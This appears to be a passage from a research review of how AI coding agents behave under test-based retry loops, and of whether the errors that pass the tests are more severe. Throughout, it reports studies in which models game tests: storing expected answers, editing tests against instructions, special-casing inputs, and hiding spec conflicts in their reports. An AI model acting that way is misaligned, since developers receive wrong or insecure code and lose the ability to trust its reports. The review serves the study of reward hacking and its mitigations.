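Zhao and colleagues write that this agent was not gaming the tests deliberately. When they sorted programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, and far more programs had features that didn't work together or failed on unusual inputs. Weaker models produced fewer genuine solutions and more programs of the database kind, so ability probably explains most of the difference between weak and strong models on SpecBench.

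Larger programs tend to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which a tenth of runs exceed, grows by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (the abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. But length explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to any single task.

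Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests. The benchmark also tests large programs more thinly, because its long tasks have about nine times as much code as its short ones but almost the same number of visible tests (54 on average, compared with 53).

### A real compiler and a table of answers

One of the tasks is to write a compiler for the programming language C, with 46 visible and 299 hidden tests. During a single run, Codex produced both of these programs:

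| Program | Length | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Table of stored answers | 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The first program was a genuine compiler. The second stored the expected results for the visible tests and could not compile anything else. The search method, AIDE, selected the second program because it ranks programs by their scores on the visible tests.

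A retry loop that requires every test to pass would have accepted neither program at that point. But the table failed only about one test, while the genuine compiler failed about 22, so with more attempts the loop would probably have accepted the table. A few tests hidden from the agent would have been enough to reverse that choice.

The gap alone would not have been reliable either. On this task, AIDE's runs had gaps between 0 and 99 points, with a median of 55, and the gaps of 0 came from compilers that didn't work at all and so failed every test.

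Human guidance reduces the problem. Claude's C Compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision, passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. In nearly all its failures, it accepted an invalid program, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The project had relied on a well-known suite of more than 900 C programs, which checks that valid programs run correctly but not that a compiler rejects invalid ones. The 83.3 percent also overstates how well the compiler does on new tests, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from that same suite. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about two thirds of the rest.

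### Longer searches and richer tests

The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and with Codex and Claude Code it started small and grew in the later steps. The largest gaps often grew too, though less clearly with Autoresearch, a search method that refines one program and keeps the best-scoring version so far. If agents had begun with narrow programs and gradually turned them into complete ones, the gap would have shrunk instead.

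An earlier version of the study found a stronger effect. Three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, spent up to 100 steps speeding up small programs for graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the program on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole AI model with it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 after 100. Zhao and colleagues count every such case as reward hacking, which is probably too harsh, because a faster program may leave total training time unchanged if training spends little time on it.

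They also had the models review their own work for signs of gaming. This lowered the rate from 78.5 to about 60 percent in two of four versions of the procedure and did nothing in the other two. On a second set of problems, one version raised it from 44.1 to 64.8 percent.

Better tests also had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added combinations of features to the visible tests and kept the hidden tests the same, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 to 9 points. That task has only 11 hidden tests, so 9 points is about one test. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. The researchers argue that more tests help if an agent could have combined the features but had no signal that it should, and don't help if it finds the combination too hard. They also say that the compiler's added tests placed conflicting requirements on closely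 connected code.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a single edge input blocked most wrong repairs. The programs were short, and the models usually needed only one fact about a software update to repair them correctly.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured deliberate gaming by giving models tests they couldn't pass honestly. It took 103 competition problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 GitHub issues from SWE-bench, and used a model to change the tests so that they contradicted the specification. In "one-off" tasks, a single expected value is wrong. For example, a test might require a function that recognizes prime numbers to reject 7. In "conflicting" tasks, the original test remains and an added one requires a different result.

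Agents had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. Any pass therefore violates the specification or the instructions, and Zhong and colleagues count it as cheating. Agents could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failed tests, so the setup is a retry loop.

GPT-5 was the best of the eight models at the original tasks. It cheated on 76 percent of the one-off GitHub issues and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off competition problems. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

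Some models edited the tests despite the instruction, and others wrote code that handled the tested cases specially. On the conflicting issues, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods. Making the test files read-only therefore helped with Opus 4.1 but didn't stop models that gamed the tests through their own code. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks.

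Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised the cheating rate on issues with contradictory tests from 33 to 38 percent and the pass rate on the original issues from 80 to 83 percent. At these rates, retries add more cheats than ordinary passes only if more than three eighths of the issues have contradictory tests. A developer who thinks a cheat does more harm than a correct solution does good would want to stop retrying at a lower fraction.

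Some of the benchmark's tasks have faults that Zhong and colleagues didn't intend. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 one-off issues and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files were broken (some didn't compile, for example). The original quality check would not have caught these, because it kept a task if the correct solution failed the altered tests, and every solution fails a test file that can't run. An agent that repairs such a file may be acting in good faith, so GPT-5's exact rates on the issues are less certain than they look.

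### Why the benchmarks point in opposite directions

Stronger models do better on SpecBench and worse on ImpossibleBench. Let *h* be the probability that a model solves a task honestly, and *g* the probability that it passes the visible tests in some other way when it doesn't. With one attempt,

delivered-error rate = (1 − *h*) × *g*

If the tests contradict the specification, *h* is 0 and the rate is simply *g*. With invented figures, a model can do better on one kind of task and worse on the other:

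| | *h* on solvable tasks | *g* | Errors on solvable tasks | Errors on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% | 20% |
| Stronger model | 0.9 | 0.5 | 5% | 50% |

In SpecBench, nearly every program passed nearly all the visible tests, so *g* was high for weak and strong models alike, and the difference between them came from *h*. ImpossibleBench measures only *g*, and a weak model may have a low cheating rate there because it lacks the skill to pass a contradictory test. Zhong and colleagues expected more cheating on harder issues but found more on the impossible versions of easier ones, perhaps because an agent has to understand the code before it can find a way around the test.

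A team choosing a model therefore needs to know how often the team's tests are wrong. Tests written by people for established projects seldom contradict the specification outright, but *Built on Broken Assumptions* showed that model-written tests often reject correct programs. With tests that reject correct programs, the stronger model may just be quicker to produce a wrong program that passes.

### Telling gaming from an honest failure

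Most programming tasks are solvable, and models sometimes game the tests on those too. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard competition problems in a folder where they could read and edit some of the tests, and kept the other tests hidden. The tests were sound for 145 of the problems, but for the other nine they rejected some valid answers or contained mistakes.

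Gabor and colleagues separated gaming, such as storing the expected answers or altering the tests, from what they call heuristic solutions. A heuristic solution might work on small inputs but return a fixed answer for large ones. It could be a model's best effort at a problem it can't solve. The table covers the 145 problems with sound tests. The last column counts solutions that passed all the visible tests but weren't right, and is calculated from the published percentages.

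| Agent | Legitimate and correct | Gamed the tests | Heuristic solution | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 77.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2 of 114 (1.8%) |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0% | 1 of 92 (1.1%) |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 42.1% | 2.1% | 20.7% | 9 of 70 (12.9%) |

Claude Code solved the fewest problems and had by far the highest false-acceptance share. Of its nine false acceptances, six were heuristic solutions, two were too slow, and only one had stored answers. This is more evidence for claim 1 and again suggests that weaker models' false acceptances come mainly from inability. The counts are small, though, and each model ran in its own developer's agent.

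The order was different on the nine problems with faulty tests, where Codex stored answers on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but all three gamed the tests far more often when an honest solution might not pass.

Hidden tests didn't separate gaming from honest failure very well. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed them all because the competition's own tests were too weak to expose the fault. The hidden tests also flagged four honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Flagging those four is a problem only when measuring intent, since a developer would want to know about them too.

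Language models acting as judges did better. GPT-5 read the final code and caught every confirmed case on the sound problems, with one false alarm, though there were only 12 cases in all. Judging is much harder in large projects. In *ImpossibleBench*, judges caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating on competition problems but only 42 to 65 percent on GitHub issues. One judge accepted a patch that did the opposite of the requested change, because the agent had described it as preserving "backward compatibility". *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current methods for measuring reward hacking underdeveloped, partly because they rely so often on such judges.

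### Current models

Experiments from late 2026 show no consistent relation between a model's strength and its tendency to game tests. The largest differences are between developers. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models 20 simple Python tasks, such as recognizing palindromes. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

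| Model | Cheated | Clearly explained the conflict when cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 (65%) | 23 of 78 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 (69%) | 30 of 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 (69%) | 70 of 83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 (86%) | 19 of 103 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 (100%) | 0 of 120 |

In 97 percent of the 467 cheating episodes, two judge models agreed that the agent's reasoning recognized the conflict between the test and the specification. In about a third, the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating. Most of the agents' reports didn't clearly explain the conflict, so the developer would see passing tests and have no reason to look further. One can argue that an agent told that acceptance depends on the tests has two conflicting instructions and may follow either, but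 that doesn't excuse failing to explain the conflict clearly.

Sonnet 5.5 did much worse in another experiment. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran three Claude models on the competition problems from ImpossibleBench:

| Model | Cheated on one-off tasks | Cheated on all impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 39 of 180 (21.7%) |
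| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 5 of 180 (2.8%) |

The cheapest model, Haiku 5.5, cheated least, and the middle one, Sonnet 5.5, cheated most. Haiku passed 57 of the 60 original problems, so it can write such programs. Sonnet cheated on 43 percent of the one-off tasks here but on none in Ozer and Nti's experiment, although both kinds of task contain one wrong test. The two experiments differed in the difficulty of their problems and in their instructions, and either difference might explain the gap. A cheating rate from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in a company's own retry loop.

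Ghosh also checked whether retrying makes cheating more likely, and found that cheating did not follow a run of failures. Across 55 cheats, the median came at the agent's fourth turn, and 16 came before the agent had run any tests. The number of failed test runs beforehand predicted cheating no better than chance. Ozer and Nti did find that a message about repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68 to 86 percent among the three models that cheated in their main experiment, but the analysis was exploratory, and such a message is harsher than ordinary test output.

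A retry loop accepts code once it passes the tests, and that rule may itself encourage gaming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna problems with one faulty test and forbade it to game that test. Working alone, the model gamed the test 7 percent of the time. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, it did so in 30 of 68 cases (44 percent). Claude Opus 5.5 obeyed the ban in every case.

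Repair can then encourage more cheating by keeping an earlier cheat in the prompt. When Vaid showed Luna an accepted cheat labeled as its own earlier attempt, Luna cheated in 72 of 84 cases. In an experiment with teams of agents, 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat in the team's record still cheated, even though an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat. If a reviewer catches a cheat, it seems safer to remove it from the prompt before the next attempt, much as resampling does.

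In Anthropic's own tests, newer models game less. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model). When told not to cheat, Mythos Preview still cheated on 20.0 percent and Opus 4.6 on 37.5 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which now has a successor, reports that the model's rate of successful cheating in training was at or near the lowest of any recent model. Mythos 5.1 also used leaked answers without telling the user much less often than Claude Opus 5. Gabor and colleagues saw a similar decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, but they warn that better models may instead game harder tasks, which a fixed benchmark doesn't contain.

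*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found some support for that warning. Nearly every frontier model tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems, even though the environment contained no answer. The coding-tool company Cursor reports that this is far more common in newer, more advanced models than in older ones, though not in GPT models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.2 percent on a set of coding tasks in the standard setup and 82.0 percent in a stricter one.

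Copying an existing fix distorts a benchmark score, but the copied fix is usually right. Copying therefore produces fewer hidden errors than writing code that special-cases a test, which leaves wrong code in the product. Even if stronger models copy more fixes, that doesn't mean more of their wrong code gets accepted.

### Letting the agent stop and ask

An agent facing a faulty test in an ordinary retry loop can only pass it or keep failing. Zhong and colleagues let agents that found an error in the task end the run immediately by requesting human help. On the conflicting GitHub issues, this lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The models also solved slightly fewer of the original issues, presumably because they sometimes asked for help when they didn't need it.

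Clear instructions matter just as much. On conflicting competition problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time when told to follow the specification and pass all the tests, but only 1 percent when told to stop and explain any faulty test and not to write code to fit it. Under the stricter instructions, o3 still cheated 33 percent of the time.

In simple tasks, one sentence of instruction was enough to prevent current models from cheating. Ozer and Nti told all seven models that the specification takes priority over a contradictory test and that reporting the conflict is acceptable. None of them cheated in 280 episodes, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had cheated every time without the sentence.

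Permission to report a problem helps only if the agent knows there is one. If its database handles each feature correctly in isolation and passes all the visible tests, the agent has no sign of a problem to report.

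## Whether the errors that pass are more severe

Most of the experiments so far count wrong results without asking how much harm each one would do. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the two questions. It defines an agent's risk as the probability that the agent breaks a rule, multiplied by the average severity when it does. If an agent breaks several rules in one task, only the worst violation counts, so a pile of trivial errors can't outweigh a disaster. The same split works for a retry loop:

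expected harm per task = delivered-error rate × average severity of a delivered error

Claim 2 is about the second factor.

### How tests can concentrate severe errors

As an invented example, suppose a model produces 1,000 wrong results. Of these, 900 have an ordinary defect, such as a wrong total, and the tests catch 95 percent of them. The other 100 have a severe but rarely triggered defect, such as the empty list that wipes the customer table, and the tests catch only 30 percent of them.

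| Defect | Wrong results | Caught by the tests | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Severe | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 885 | 115 |

Before testing, 10 percent of the errors were severe. Among the accepted errors, 70 of 115, or 61 percent, were severe. The tests removed 30 severe errors and added none, but the severe share rose because they removed far more ordinary errors.

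The effect is easiest to see in odds:

odds of severe after testing = odds of severe before testing × (share of severe defects missed ÷ share of ordinary defects missed)

In this example, the odds that an accepted error is severe are 1/9 × (0.70 ÷ 0.05), or about 1.56 to 1. If the tests missed both kinds of error equally often, the ratio in brackets would be 1 and the share of severe errors would stay at 10 percent. If severe errors were easier to catch, the share would fall. For example, if the tests caught 99 percent of them, 1 in 46 accepted errors would be severe.

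Testing raises the share of severe errors among those that remain only if severe errors are harder to detect than minor ones, and that isn't always so. Almost any test will catch a function that corrupts every record it touches, while a misaligned heading on a rarely visited page may escape every test and harm nobody.

The calculation does not depend on how good the model is. If a stronger model made only 100 mistakes, with the same mixture of defects, 61 percent of its accepted errors would also be severe. If it had stopped making simple mistakes, so that 30 percent of its wrong results were severe, the figure after testing would be 86 percent. Its average hidden error would then be more harmful than the weaker model's, although it would have far fewer hidden errors.

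Independent retries on a single task don't change the mixture of accepted errors either. Let *q*ₒ be the chance that an attempt has an ordinary defect and passes, and *q*ₛ the chance that it has a severe defect and passes. The severe share of the accepted errors is *q*ₛ/(*q*ₒ + *q*ₛ), whatever the attempt limit. But retries raise the number of tasks on which the loop delivers a severe error. In the next table, a weaker model's attempts are correct 20 percent of the time and a stronger model's 80 percent. Every correct attempt passes, and both models' wrong attempts have the same mixture of defects as in the first example.

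| | Severe share of delivered errors | Severe error delivered, one attempt | Severe error delivered, up to twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 61% | 5.6% of tasks | 19.2% of tasks |
| Stronger model | 61% | 1.4% of tasks | 1.7% of tasks |

The table assumes that Claim 2 is false, yet the weaker model in a loop still delivers eleven times as many severe errors as the stronger one. A company that sees severe errors more often after switching to a cheap model that retries therefore can't conclude that the cheap model's errors are worse, because it may be receiving more errors of every kind.

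Retrying could still change the proportion of severe errors in two ways. First, over a whole workload, retries go mostly to hard tasks, where errors may be more or less severe than on other tasks. Second, each repair starts from a failure the tests caught, and the loop stops when they pass, so a repair could replace that failure with a more severe error that the tests miss. In the deletion example, a test caught the first attempt deleting too few records, but the attempt that passed could delete all of them.

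### Security flaws that ordinary tests miss

Security flaws are the best-documented errors that are often severe and hard for ordinary tests to catch. They do nothing until somebody sends input that no honest user would send, and functional tests rarely include such input.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for security flaws in code from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model. They ran it in seven agent frameworks on 150 Python tasks that called for secure code, and got 1,030 usable runs. In 252 of these, the code passed the functional checks but a later security check flagged it. Manual review confirmed that 170 of the 252 were vulnerable and rated their severity as critical in 22 cases, high in 53, medium in 94 and low in 1.

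In one case, an agent was asked to repair code that built a system command from user input. It limited the length of the input and renamed some variables, but left the command as it was. The tests passed because they contained only harmless input.

Of the confirmed flaws, 44 percent were graded high or critical, so these hidden errors were clearly not trivial. But Bai and colleagues didn't grade the failures that the tests caught, so we can't tell from these grades whether the errors that pass are more severe than the ones tests catch. The screening also affected the result. Code reached the reviewer only if a scanner reported a high-severity problem or the code's estimated exploitability passed a threshold, which probably explains why only one flaw was graded low.

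On 26 tasks, three or more of the seven frameworks produced the same type of flaw, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 flaws. The model or the task description could be the reason, since both were the same for every framework. If a model tends to repeat a flaw on a given task, retrying is unlikely to remove it. Reviewer agents, which several frameworks include, rarely noticed these flaws.

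### The same code scored for function and for security

Researchers can compare models by running two sets of hidden tests on the same code, one that checks whether it works and one that attacks it. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each task removes the function, the file or the larger body of code that had contained the flaw. Agents had to rewrite the missing code from a specification that describes what it should do but never mentions security. Each agent made one attempt per task and saw neither set of tests.

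| Model | Passed functional tests | Vulnerable among those that passed | Vulnerable and passed, among all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 297 of 410 (72%) | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 290 of 401 (72%) | 64% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 303 of 402 (75%) | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 296 of 392 (76%) | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 250 of 331 (76%) | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 337 of 411 (82%) | 75% |

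If a developer had accepted all code that passed the functional tests, the last two columns would be minimum values for the false-acceptance share and the delivered-error rate. The percentages are far higher than for ordinary software because the benchmark contains only tasks on which the original programmers had made a dangerous mistake, so the comparison between models is more informative. Kimi K3 passed the functional tests most often but had the largest share of vulnerable code, so passing more functional tests did not mean writing more secure code. DeepSeek V4 Pro delivered the fewest vulnerable programs only because it completed the fewest tasks, and a retry loop would probably remove that advantage by letting it complete more.

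Individual tasks give mixed evidence on claim 3. In one task, models had to rebuild the part of a program that imports configuration files. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own, found and fixed a problem with damaged files, and passed all 14 functional tests. But it read the files with a library's default settings, which let an uploaded file run code on the server. None of its checks used a malicious file. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 also used the default settings, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode.

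On a task from an image library, the result was reversed. Only GPT-5.6 Sol left out a check for an empty list, the same omission as in the deletion function, and its program crashed on malformed images. On a task that involved fetching content from an address, all six models wrote code that would read files anywhere on the server's disk. No model produced working and secure code on 252 of the benchmark's 450 tasks, so paying for a different one of these models would not have helped on those tasks.

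Better instructions made more difference than the choice among these models. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities and reran four of the models. The share of tasks with working and secure code rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21.3 to 38.2 percent for GLM-5.3 and from 22.0 to 37.6 percent for Qwen3.8-Max, but only from 18.0 to 19.1 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The four models had scored similarly without the added sentence, so a stronger model's advantage may not show until someone asks for the property that matters.

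Taking more steps did not help in the same way. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task and had the most secure results, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 took about twice as many steps. For most models, secure and vulnerable programs took about the same number of steps. Wu and colleagues conclude that security depends on choices made while writing the code, not on later checking.

All six are large models, so the benchmark doesn't compare cheap models with expensive ones. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) makes that comparison with 32 models from seven families, using flagship and compact versions from three successive releases of each. Compact models usually wrote less secure code than flagships of the same family, with notable exceptions such as Gemini 3.7 Flash. Newer models were safer than older ones, but every family still produced code that passed the functional tests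 and failed the security tests. This supports claim 3 as a tendency for security flaws, but there are enough exceptions that a buyer should test the particular model.

These benchmarks also count flaws without rating their severity. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) uses finer categories, including "correct but vulnerable" for code with the original flaw and "correct but suspicious" for code in which a scanner detects a new risk. These categories reflect how certain the flaw is rather than how much harm it could do.

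### Severity grades from static analysis

Static analyzers inspect code without running it and report suspicious patterns, usually with a severity grade. They can process thousands of programs, so researchers have used them to compare how severe different models' defects are.

Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025), in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, had five models solve 4,442 Java tasks and checked the programs with SonarQube, an analyzer made by their employer, Sonar. SonarQube grades the severity of each problem as blocker, critical, major or minor. The table covers only the problems SonarQube classifies as bugs. The test results come from the two sets of tasks that included tests.

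| Model | Passed tests | Bugs | Blocker | Blocker or critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77.0% | 423 | 13.7% | 18.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5% | 352 | 7.1% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 406 | 7.1% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.5% | 398 | 13.8% | 18.6% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 60.4% | 247 | 9.2% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 passed more tests than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of its bugs rated as blockers was almost twice as high. Sabra and colleagues take this as a sign that better test results can come with more severe bugs. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, and it contradicts claim 2.

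However, the blocker grade is a weaker sign of severity than it seems, because most of these bugs break a single rule, which requires a program to close files and network connections after use. That rule accounts for 54 of about 58 blocker bugs in Sonnet 4's code, 25 of about 29 in GPT-4o's and 50 of about 55 in Llama's. Leaving a connection open can eventually bring down a busy server, but it does little harm in a short exercise. The blocker counts therefore mostly reflect how often each model leaves files or connections open, and Sonnet 4 had more chances to do so than OpenCoder-8B because it wrote three times as much code.

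The ranking also depends on which severity levels are counted. OpenCoder-8B, the smallest model, had the highest share of bugs rated blocker or critical. For security vulnerabilities, which SonarQube lists separately, the blocker share was 56 to 60 percent for the two Claude models and 63 to 71 percent for the other three. This tends to support claim 2, but the shares are based on only 67 to 141 vulnerabilities per model.

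Other comparisons found little connection between how often a model's code is vulnerable and how severe the flaws are. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports results for seven models on 500 prompts each. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, produced vulnerable code less often than GPT-4.1 (49.2 versus 54.0 percent of outputs) but had more critical findings (155 versus 142). Across the seven models, between 61 and 67 percent of the findings graded critical or high were critical, although the share of vulnerable outputs ranged from 48 to 62 percent.

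*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found even smaller differences between three models. Each vulnerability has a score under CVSS, a standard scale of severity, and the models' total scores differed by less than 10 percent. Nine of the 17 vulnerabilities appeared in code from all three models.

The mix of severities can vary between models by more than that. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) covers 995 vulnerabilities, of which 33 percent were critical. IBM's watsonx had the second-lowest number of vulnerabilities but the highest number of critical ones. By the published percentages, about half of its vulnerabilities were critical. A team that compared models only by their number of vulnerabilities would have rated it among the best.

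Static analysis has two weaknesses as evidence on claim 2. First, the tools examine all the code a model wrote, including code that failed its tests, whereas a retry loop delivers only code that passed. If tests catch severe and ordinary defects at different rates, the proportion of severe defects may be quite different in the delivered code. Second, the tools grade severity by the pattern in the code, regardless of where the code is used. SonarQube rates a hard-coded password as a blocker whether the program is for a bank or a classroom exercise.

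Short exercises offer few chances to do real harm. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) analyzed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for competition problems. Security findings were so rare that most of the averages they list round to zero. Models differed most in how easy their code was to maintain, and more moderately in reliability. A program that reads numbers and prints an answer has no customer table to delete, so a benchmark of such problems can't show which model would delete one.

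*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) uses a grading scheme closer to what testing claim 2 requires. It classifies a bug by its impact (cosmetic, degraded, broken or corruption), by whether it is silent or loud, and by whether the conditions that trigger it are broad, narrow or rare. If researchers graded both caught and accepted errors this way, they could check directly whether the severe errors are the ones that tests miss.

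### What project maintainers rejected

Human reviewers can judge an error in its context, which an analyzer can't. In a review from March 2026, four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest examined 296 AI-written patches for real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and the maintainers did not know who or what had written them.

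The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged in the past, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Adjusted for this strictness, the share of AI patches that the maintainers would merge averaged 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests (standard error 2.7). They would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches. The tests seldom failed valid patches. Among the patches that failed, the maintainers found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues.

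For each rejected patch the maintainers gave a main reason. From least to most serious, these were poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and failure to fix the issue. The pattern changed from model to model:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more patches that passed without fixing the issue.
- Claude Opus 4 had many fewer patches that failed the tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the improvement, though, consisted of patches that the maintainers then rejected for poor code quality.
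- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

The change from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 fits the idea that a stronger model's remaining faults are milder, but 3.7 Sonnet had more serious failures than the weaker 3.5 Sonnet among patches that passed the tests. This may be partly because more of 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed, so more of its mistakes reached the maintainers.

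The order of the reasons reflects how far a patch is from being acceptable, not how much harm it could do. A patch that fails to fix an issue may leave the project as it was. A patch that damages other code ranks as less serious but could break programs that previously worked. Poor code quality does no immediate damage, although in experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, code that broke style instructions was more likely to be wrong.

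The review is good evidence that tests let serious errors through, but it doesn't show whether a cheap model in a retry loop would produce worse ones. None of the five models was cheap when released, and each submitted a single solution without reviewer feedback. Part of the gap might close if agents could respond to comments as human contributors do.

### Security over repeated revisions

Each retry rewrites the code and can remove a safeguard that no test covers. Two experiments tracked the security of programs through ten rounds of revision. In most conditions, the model was asked to improve a working program, and the next round started from its output whether or not that output passed any tests. The experiments therefore show what repeated rewriting can do, but not what happens when a loop stops as soon as the tests pass.

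*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) started with ten C and Java programs that security tools and experts had found free of vulnerabilities. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, which produced 400 versions. Versions averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10.

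| Instruction | Distinct vulnerabilities | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Make the code faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 (30%) |
| Add features | 158 | 29 (18%) |
| Improve security | 38 | 7 (18%) |
| Improve the code, with no further detail | 67 | 14 (21%) |

Requests for faster code led to the largest share of critical flaws. In one series, the model removed input-size checks in the first round, and by the seventh it had written its own memory management code, which could use memory after releasing it in several ways. Even requests for better security introduced new flaws, often because the model replaced a standard encryption routine with its own.

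The abstract reports that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6 percent within five rounds. The results give no figures for severity by round, so the baseline for this increase is unclear, especially since the original programs had no known vulnerabilities. The rise in the total number of vulnerabilities is well supported, but the results don't establish whether the typical flaw also became more severe.

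*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) used 24 programs in Python and Java and the same four kinds of instruction, again for ten rounds. In 43.7 percent of 96 series with GPT-4o, a scanner found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start. The study then compared three other models, counting only vulnerabilities graded critical or high. These increased in 10.5 percent of series with GPT-5 Nano (OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model), 6.2 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2 percent with DeepSeek-V3. The cheap model did worst, which fits the suspicion about cheap loops. But when Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed the programs for reliability problems, such as unfinished functions, it found an increase in 52.5 percent of Sonnet 4.5's series and 42.5 percent of GPT-5 Nano's.

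In a part of the experiment that more closely resembles a retry loop, Chen, Bian and colleagues had GPT-5 Nano revise the programs under several rules for accepting a revision. Claude Opus 4.5 then looked for security problems that a scanner would miss, such as a deleted input check.

| What a revision had to pass | Series that ended with more such problems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.5% |
| The tests | 22.9% |
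| A security scan | 20.8% |
| The tests and a security scan | 12.5% |
| The researchers' full method | 2.1% |

Hidden damage nearly doubled when revisions had to pass the tests, but the difference could be chance. If each rule covered 96 series, as in the main comparison, the difference is 22 series against 12, and the series come from only 24 programs. Requiring both the tests and the scan gave the same result as requiring nothing, which is hard to explain if the tests themselves do harm. It is safer to conclude that passing the tests gave no protection against this kind of damage.

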